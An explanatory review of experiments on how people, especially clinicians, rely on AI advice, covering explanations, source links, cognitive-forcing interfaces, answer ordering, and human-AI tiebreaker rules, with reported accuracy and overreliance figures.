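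Some decisions have no single correct answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. They asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 health equity proposals. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal, with or without a rationale, while a control group worked without AI. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, which they could check against the facts in the application, the rationale made no clear difference. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

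The same team's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) covers 3,002 decisions from this experiment. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but the rationales did not improve them further. A newer version compares the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the panel thought should have advanced. These extra rejections are less certain to be errors than a missed melanoma, because a panel's opinion is a weaker standard than a confirmed diagnosis, especially for unconventional ideas.

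### Heat maps, similar images and highlighted words

Marking the evidence shows people where to look, which should save some of the effort of checking. In the X-ray study, this worked best in combination with text. When good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, people were 6.3 points more accurate with both the heat map and the rationale than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. This is probably because they could compare the two and see that something was wrong if, for example, the text described fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlighted the right shoulder.

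However, a clinician at work does not know whether the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice. When the two did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, although this second result could be due to chance. The explanations also took time to read, with participants averaging 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, about 40 with a heat map and 43 with both.

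Xu and colleagues also tested heat maps on lay people, along with a display of similar skin images. Neither made wrong advice easier to spot. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 15.3 points with heat maps and 17.0 with similar images, compared with 14.6 with the prediction alone. Comparing photographs is quick, but the system showed only images with the same diagnosis as its prediction. Someone wrongly told that a mole was melanoma therefore saw real melanomas that looked like it. Including harmless moles as well might have helped people more.

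Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, meaning for effort rather than ability. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%. Averaged over both groups, people agreed with wrong advice 71% of the time when they saw only the AI's verdict, 77% when it came with written reasons, 72% when the words supporting it were highlighted, and 78% with both. Only the written reasons had a statistically clear effect. Not all of these errors can be attributed to the AI, because participants got 53% of the same kind of items wrong without it.

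Highlighting neither increased nor reduced overreliance. Participants took 6 to 7 seconds per item with the verdict alone and 10 to 13 seconds with any explanation. Highlighted words took them at least as long as written reasons, so the highlights did not save effort overall. The highlights showed which words the model had classified as effective praise, but participants still had to decide whether the classification was correct. In the X-ray study, adding heat maps cancelled the harm of written explanations, but adding highlights to written reasons did not do so here.

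### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets a reader check an answer against something the AI did not write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so agreement with wrong answers was high from the start.

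| What came with the chatbot's answer | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Written explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links were the only addition that clearly improved both rates. When a written explanation appeared alongside them, most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared. People may have felt that the explanation had already given them what they needed. They opened links slightly less often when an explanation was present, though this difference was not statistically clear.

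Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. Accuracy was 60.1% when people opened one and 49.2% when they did not, but those who clicked may have been more careful in general. Some who didn't click took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, and links raised people's average confidence even when the answer was wrong. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but if a chatbot cites pages that repeat its mistake, opening them could make overreliance worse.

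Kim and colleagues also found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so agreement may have been lower partly because those questions were easier.

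### More detail and displayed confidence

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy in Breast Cancer*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians AI advice on breast cancer diagnosis with increasing levels of explanation. More explanation did not consistently raise their trust or accuracy.

A companion paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), looked at displayed confidence and cognitive load, the mental demand of a task. When the system showed high confidence, clinicians trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When it showed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer to decide. Some explanation features also increased their stress. The experiment had only 28 participants, who saw the versions one after another, so it cannot cleanly separate the effect of each feature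 from practice or fatigue.

Showing an AI's uncertainty may not protect people from wrong advice if a convincing explanation comes with it. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. They suggest that the probabilities left students uncertain and the explanation then convinced them of the wrong answer.

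Some newer language models also show the reasoning they produce before an answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the law school admission test. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer did no better than those who saw the answer alone.

### Does an explanation help if people can check it quickly?

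The table shows how explanations changed accuracy on right and wrong advice, in percentage points, compared with the same AI's advice alone. The figures for Chen and colleagues are averages over their two groups.

| Explanation | AI accuracy | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | 73% | +6.3 | −4.9 | 44% |
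| Written, lay people (Xu and colleagues) | 83% | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |
| Written, tutors and online workers (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | +3.4 | −6.6 | 66% |
| Written, lay people (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | +11.0 | −4.6 | 29% |
| Similar images, lay people (Xu and colleagues) | 83% | +2.3 | −2.4 | 51% |
| Highlighted words, tutors and online workers (Chen and colleagues) | 80% | +2.0 | −1.6 | No clear effect |
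| Links to sources, lay people (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | +6.2 | +10.0 | None: better on both |

The last column follows from a simple calculation. If an explanation adds *g* points on right advice and costs *l* points on wrong advice, it raises overall accuracy when

AI accuracy > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In all four rows for written explanations, the AI was more accurate than the break-even point, so people gained more on right advice than they lost on wrong advice, even though the explanations made them more likely to accept errors. The average gains were small, and in the tutoring study the difference was not statistically clear. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a more or less accurate AI, which they might not. An average also treats all errors as equal, although a missed melanoma matters far more than an unnecessary check-up.

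Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies suggested that explanations reduce overreliance when they make it easy to check for errors. The results for links fit this idea, since a person can open the linked page and find the answer. So do the results for innovation proposals, where rationales swayed people on matters of judgment but not on facts they could look up.

Ease of checking is not enough, though. In the X-ray study, a clinician could confirm that a rationale described the image correctly and still accept the wrong diagnosis. A check is useful only if its result tends to be different when the advice is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is right 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. If the explanation passes the reader's check in 95% of cases when the advice is right but only 30% when it is wrong, a pass raises the odds to

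4 × 0.95/0.30 ≈ 12.7 to 1

or 93%, and a failure lowers the probability to about 22%. If the explanation passes 95% of the time in both cases, the reader has done the work of checking and should still put the chance at 80%. A highlighted path that crosses a wall in a maze is an excellent check in this sense, because right paths never do. Similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction are a poor one, because they nearly always look like support.

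The contradictory chatbot explanations fit the claim less well. Comparing 213 million with 430 million takes seconds and shows that the answer is wrong, but readers still missed about 70% of the wrong answers with such contradictions. People who have no reason to suspect an error may not make even a very quick check, as the account based on rules of thumb would predict.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis as a short answer of about 60 words, as a step-by-step rationale of about 190 words, or as a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for or against each. Radiologists given the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than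 those given the short answer. They followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, much like the short-answer group, although they had read a far longer argument for it.

Expertise may explain part of this. A radiologist with 13 years of experience can easily check each step against what he or she already knows, whereas a lay person has nothing to check it against. But the list of five diagnoses also gave the radiologists plenty to compare, and those who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list may stop doctors from considering diagnoses that are not on it.

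These rates are hard to compare because the formats also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% with short answers and 65% with the first item on the list. The groups therefore saw wrong advice on different cases, between four and seven of the 20, and a case that misleads the model in one format may also mislead radiologists. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for the model's errors. Its advantage was no longer statistically clear when the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

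## Can an interface make people think before they accept?

Designers use cognitive forcing to make people stop and look for errors they could easily spot, such as the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' chatbot explanations. They have tried delaying the advice, showing only part of the explanation, asking users questions about it and leaving out the recommendation. Most of the experiments tested lay people working alone. Two of the experiments with AI advice tested clinicians, also working alone.

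### From diagnostic training to interface design

The idea comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to prevent them by monitoring their own reasoning. For example, a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis might make a habit of asking what else could cause the symptoms. Checklists and deliberate pauses before a decision, called "diagnostic time-outs", serve the same purpose.

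Trials without AI have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one in which mental health professionals made fewer mistakes diagnosing bipolar disorder in children after training, and another in which training did not reduce medical students' errors. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested an on-screen checklist that prompted doctors and students to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Participants required to complete it solved an average of 2.8 of 10 difficult cases, compared with 3.1 in the control group. They did not clearly take longer, so some may have just clicked through the checklist. Only 76 of the 300 recruits gave usable answers, and the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Doctors and students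 who tried the checklist in separate interviews thought it had made them more careful.

### Three ways to delay the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 adults in the United States who worked online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI was right about which ingredient to replace 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in the photograph, so people could catch the error by comparing the photograph with the AI's list.

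The researchers tried three forcing designs:

- Answering first. Participants chose without help, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Advice on request. The advice appeared only if participants clicked a button.
- A forced wait. A message stated that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

For comparison, some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, with estimates of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One version of this ordinary interface also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Other participants worked without AI. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

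| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw wrong advice, and they made no clear difference to accuracy over all questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. It rose by 1 point, which implies that people with the forcing designs were about 5 points less accurate when the advice was right. By this rough calculation, they rejected enough right advice to cancel most of the benefit.

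For the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs also did not differ clearly from one another, so the experiment does not show which is best.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not clear. The main evidence that effective designs are less popular is a correlation in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to give lower ratings for trust and preference. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people dislike the designs that protect them best. But doing better could also have caused the lower ratings, because someone who has caught an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

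They then split the participants at the median by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers when they chose the ingredient to remove. Among low scorers it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically clear. On wrong advice, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Buçinca and colleagues therefore worried that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups. However, high and low scorers improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, 21 and 17 points, and the researchers did not report directly testing whether the benefit differed. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the other kind, while low scorers rated both kinds about equally.

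### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

Another approach is to explain only part of the reasoning and leave the user to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this on lay people in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

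People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations reduced this overreliance more. A full explanation of a route or a spelling correction is probably quick to check, like the highlighted paths in the maze studies, so hiding part of it may have made checking harder. Partial explanations might do better on other tasks, where full ones are persuasive and hard to verify.

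Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead tested questions that prompt users to think about an AI's plan. Many AI writing tools now show the steps they will take, and users can approve them without much thought. In an experiment with 214 people, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan before reviewing the AI's draft. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth saw no questions.

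The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing cognitive load. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company choosing between the two designs by user ratings would pick the less effective one.

### Who should answer first?

Answering before seeing the advice takes time, which matters more in an emergency department than in an online survey. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues had lay people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted accepting either of the last two as overreliance. In their second experiment,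 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could, some with countdown timers and some without. In the scores below, the inferior medicine earns half credit.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice shown at once | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, advice shown at once | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

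Without timers, the order made no clear difference. With timers, people who answered first overrelied less and scored about the same, but took about a third longer. At those speeds, a person would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 29. An emergency department with a queue of patients might reasonably prefer the faster order, unless the AI's errors were especially dangerous.

Answering before seeing the advice may help people who overrely on it more than it helps others. People who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found that these people scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. The rest did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. An interface could therefore ask for a first answer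 only from people who overrely, and only on hard cases, but the researchers did not build such an interface.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and doctor-first diagnosis among 70 US doctors. The doctors worked individually on up to six written cases in an hour, with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first. The other group wrote down their own, then gave them to the AI along with the case. The system could then combine the two opinions and comment on where they differed.

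Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion averaged 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient's care.

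This result doesn't show that doctors should always see the advice first. The AI was better than the doctors at these cases, so anchoring on its answers would mostly have helped them. The researchers also planted no errors and did not count how often doctors accepted wrong advice. Among those who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. They took a little longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but the difference was statistically clear only when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The doctors did not seem to mind the extra step. Of those who answered first, 98% enjoyed using the system, but they had volunteered for a study of AI and may have been unusually keen.

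The trial also found that the AI tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses when it saw them first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the AI even when it had instructions to disregard the doctor's input. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is little help in catching mistakes, so designers could withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has produced its own.

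### Information without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that existing forms of cognitive forcing centre on the machine's choice. They may make people read the explanation, but they don't help them assess the options the AI did not pick. Miller proposes helping people weigh the options themselves. For example, a doctor might see which findings point towards internal bleeding and which point away from it, without a recommendation.

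Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a related approach in which the AI built on people's own reasoning about investment decisions. The outcomes were slightly better than with an AI that made recommendations, but the approach took more cognitive effort and gave people fewer new ideas.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested giving clinicians information without a recommendation when they were under time pressure. The 35 participants worked in surgery, emergency medicine or critical care at six US health systems. Each worked alone through 12 vignettes based on real cases of injured children. A video presented each case in about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide which urgent treatments the child needed. The researchers analysed the decisions about blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

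Each participant did three vignettes without AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also recommended for or against each of the two treatments after the video ended. The researchers deliberately made 3 of these 12 recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% interval) |
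|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the first kind of support in each row. Only the first comparison is statistically clear. The two kinds of AI support did not differ clearly, so these results do not show that recommendations work while information alone does not. Neither kind slowed the clinicians.

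It is also unclear how much the recommendations themselves improved accuracy. In about a third of the decisions, participants had answered and moved on before a recommendation appeared. Accuracy was roughly 10 percentage points higher than without AI, but only 16 of the 408 decisions (about 4%) changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared. The recommendations may also have helped people who waited for them before answering. But participants were not clearly more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong, which is surprising if the recommendations caused the improvement.

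Because the recommendations came late, most clinicians had in effect already answered. They rarely gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation, switching in 2 of 31 cases, but they also kept a wrong answer in 51 of the 66 cases (77%) where the recommendation was right.

Eighteen participants considered the recommendations and 12 ignored them, some because they thought the advice lacked nuance. One emergency doctor found even a wrong recommendation useful as a reason to stop and think, while a surgeon found it "discomfiting" to receive advice that conflicted with a decision already made.

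Leaving out recommendations may help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than those without AI, while those who received recommendations after deciding showed no gain.

### Combining independent judgments

All these designs still rely on one person to work out whether the AI is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a "hybrid confirmation tree" that avoids this. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

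Suppose that each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The accuracy of the rule on yes-or-no questions is then

accuracy = *pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If each person is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the rule is right 0.60 + 0.11 + 0.15 = 86% of the time, which is better than one person or the AI alone.

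Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten existing datasets, not in a workplace. The datasets contained more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. Clinicians made the judgments in four of them (dermatologists in two, and doctors examining colonoscopies in two). For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference in the pooled analysis was 4.5 points.

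The real gain is smaller than the formula's result because people and AI often get the same cases wrong. The next table uses Berger and colleagues' average rates to show what happens in 100 cases. The first person and the AI disagree on about 34 of them.

| Cases where the first person and the AI disagree | Right final answers with AI advice | Right final answers with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
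| AI right (21 cases) | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong (13 cases) | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total (34 cases) | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice tended to keep their first answer. When correct advice contradicted that answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. The rule therefore helps mainly by reducing underreliance.

The rule does not protect people from the AI's errors. Compared with ordinary advice, it made final decisions 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. By the same break-even calculation as for explanations, the rule improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets it was right 77% of the time. The rule also improved detection of positive cases, such as cancers, in every dataset, but improved identification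 of negative cases in only half.

Compared with AI advice with explanations, the rule was clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in 3. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people could do only slightly better than chance, so a human tiebreaker was little help.

A tiebreaker takes a second person's time and was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the first person was a low performer, a high-performing tiebreaker made the result 17 points more accurate than giving the first person advice. With a low-performing tiebreaker, results were 1 to 3.3 points worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep senior doctors for the disagreements and leave the other cases to junior colleagues.

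The comparison gives the rule an advantage because the advised person had no colleague to consult, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments independent. A fairer test would also bring in a second person whenever the advised person rejects the AI's advice. The tiebreakers in these datasets did not know they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who knew that a colleague and the AI disagreed might examine the case more carefully, but might also ask what each had chosen, and the final judgment would then no longer be independent.

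## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

When clinicians decide alone, estimates of how often wrong AI advice leads to wrong answers range from about 7% to 80%. Clinicians should be harder to mislead than the lay people in most of the interface experiments, because they can check medical advice against their own knowledge. Some of the variation in these estimates reflects real differences in expertise and in how easy the advice is to check. Much of the rest comes from how researchers chose the errors and what they counted.

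### Two benchmarks from radiology

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no clear difference to how accurately participants diagnosed the X-rays. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but it misled them about as often as advice they thought came from a radiologist.

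About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 28% were right both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. The rest of each group were right once. Radiologists were therefore wrong in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors in about 62%. Gaube and colleagues describe the doctors who were wrong both times as "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that a doctor is especially susceptible. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error on each case, 25% would have been wrong twice, which is close to the 28% observed.

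Sánchez reports that in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience made a difference mainly when the advice was wrong. Because these figures compare right advice with wrong advice, the drop in each group includes both the loss of helpful suggestions and the harm from misleading ones.

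### Nurses, trained physicians and pathologists

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online pilot study with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short patient descriptions with an AI recommendation, which was deliberately wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the right ones. If a participant did not record a decision in time, the researchers counted it as a rejection. Without these 50 decisions, the figures are 52% and 87%.

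Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly, so they knew early on that the system made mistakes. They also rated their trust in each recommendation before learning the answer, and their ratings averaged about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. This difference could mean that people accepted advice they distrusted, or that those who spotted an error gave the advice a low rating and rejected it while everyone else trusted and accepted it. The sample was small, and the researchers did not verify that the participants were nurses or physicians.

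*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

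The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was flawed in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Flawed advice therefore still lowered scores substantially after 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot measure how much the training helped because every physician had taken the course.

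A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers call the design a nudge, but the traffic light was in effect a second opinion, so the physicians may have done better because they had more information, whether or not they thought harder.

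In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology experts moved across the 25% tumour cell threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 aided assessments. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so 7% of all aided assessments were harmful switches. The AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average, but a laboratory that cared only about the threshold might have had slightly worse results because of these switches.

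The pathologists had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. After these switches, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes these errors more severe. However, with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

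### Changing the advice instead of accepting it

Clinicians can often follow treatment advice in part. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. For each patient, the physicians chose how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible combination in advance.

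The AI gave poor advice on these cases. The researchers estimated that its recommendations would have improved on the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but not in several kinds of complex case. In the experiment, a physician who always followed the AI's recommended treatment would have made an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for decisions without AI. This difference was not statistically clear, but there was no sign that the poor advice had made decisions worse overall.

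The recommendation still influenced physicians, who chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. This increase was not clearly different for good and poor advice, which suggests some overreliance. But when the advice was poor, physicians with AI also seemed more likely to choose a neighbouring plan, one step away in fluid, vasopressor or both (39% compared with 26% without AI, though this could be due to chance). These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation. A simple count of acceptances and rejections would treat a physician who started from the AI's plan and improved it as having rejected the advice.

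Other physicians saw either two or three options to consider or a list of options to avoid, formats that the researchers had expected to leave more room for independent judgment. The share of optimal choices was 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid, and the second figure was clearly lower than with a single recommendation. Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating. A few who saw a single recommendation wrote that it had made them reconsider the patient, and one felt as if someone were watching. Too few physicians made these comments to establish why the formats differed. The radiologists in the earlier explanation experiment also did poorly with a list of possible diagnoses.

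### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians who use a system regularly can also discover its errors by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would learn from such evidence. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive, but the drug's actual effect was the same in both groups. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

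In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
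|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. About 7 more of them would have recovered with the drug. Among the untreated "highly sensitive" patients, fewer than 2 more would have recovered with it.

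Following the labels also gave the doctors less evidence that the labels were wrong. To judge whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average participant left only 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The lack of untreated patients cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment participants treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. On average, the same share of treated and untreated patients recovered, but participants still rated the useless drug at 47.

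Even without AI, people often credit a treatment when patients would have recovered anyway. The experiment had no group that saw no labels, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed to the doctors' belief in the useless drug. The 20-point gap between the two labels is better evidence of the AI's influence. The doctors also had no medical history or test results, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable without them. Lay people had behaved similarly in an earlier version of the study, so medical training appears to offer little protection when doctors cannot use their medical knowledge.

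### Evidence of low reliance

Küper and colleagues (2025) obtained a more reassuring result with 223 dermatologists who classified skin images. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on the AI overall. Low reliance does not rule out harm, however. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, possibly the same study, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without AI.

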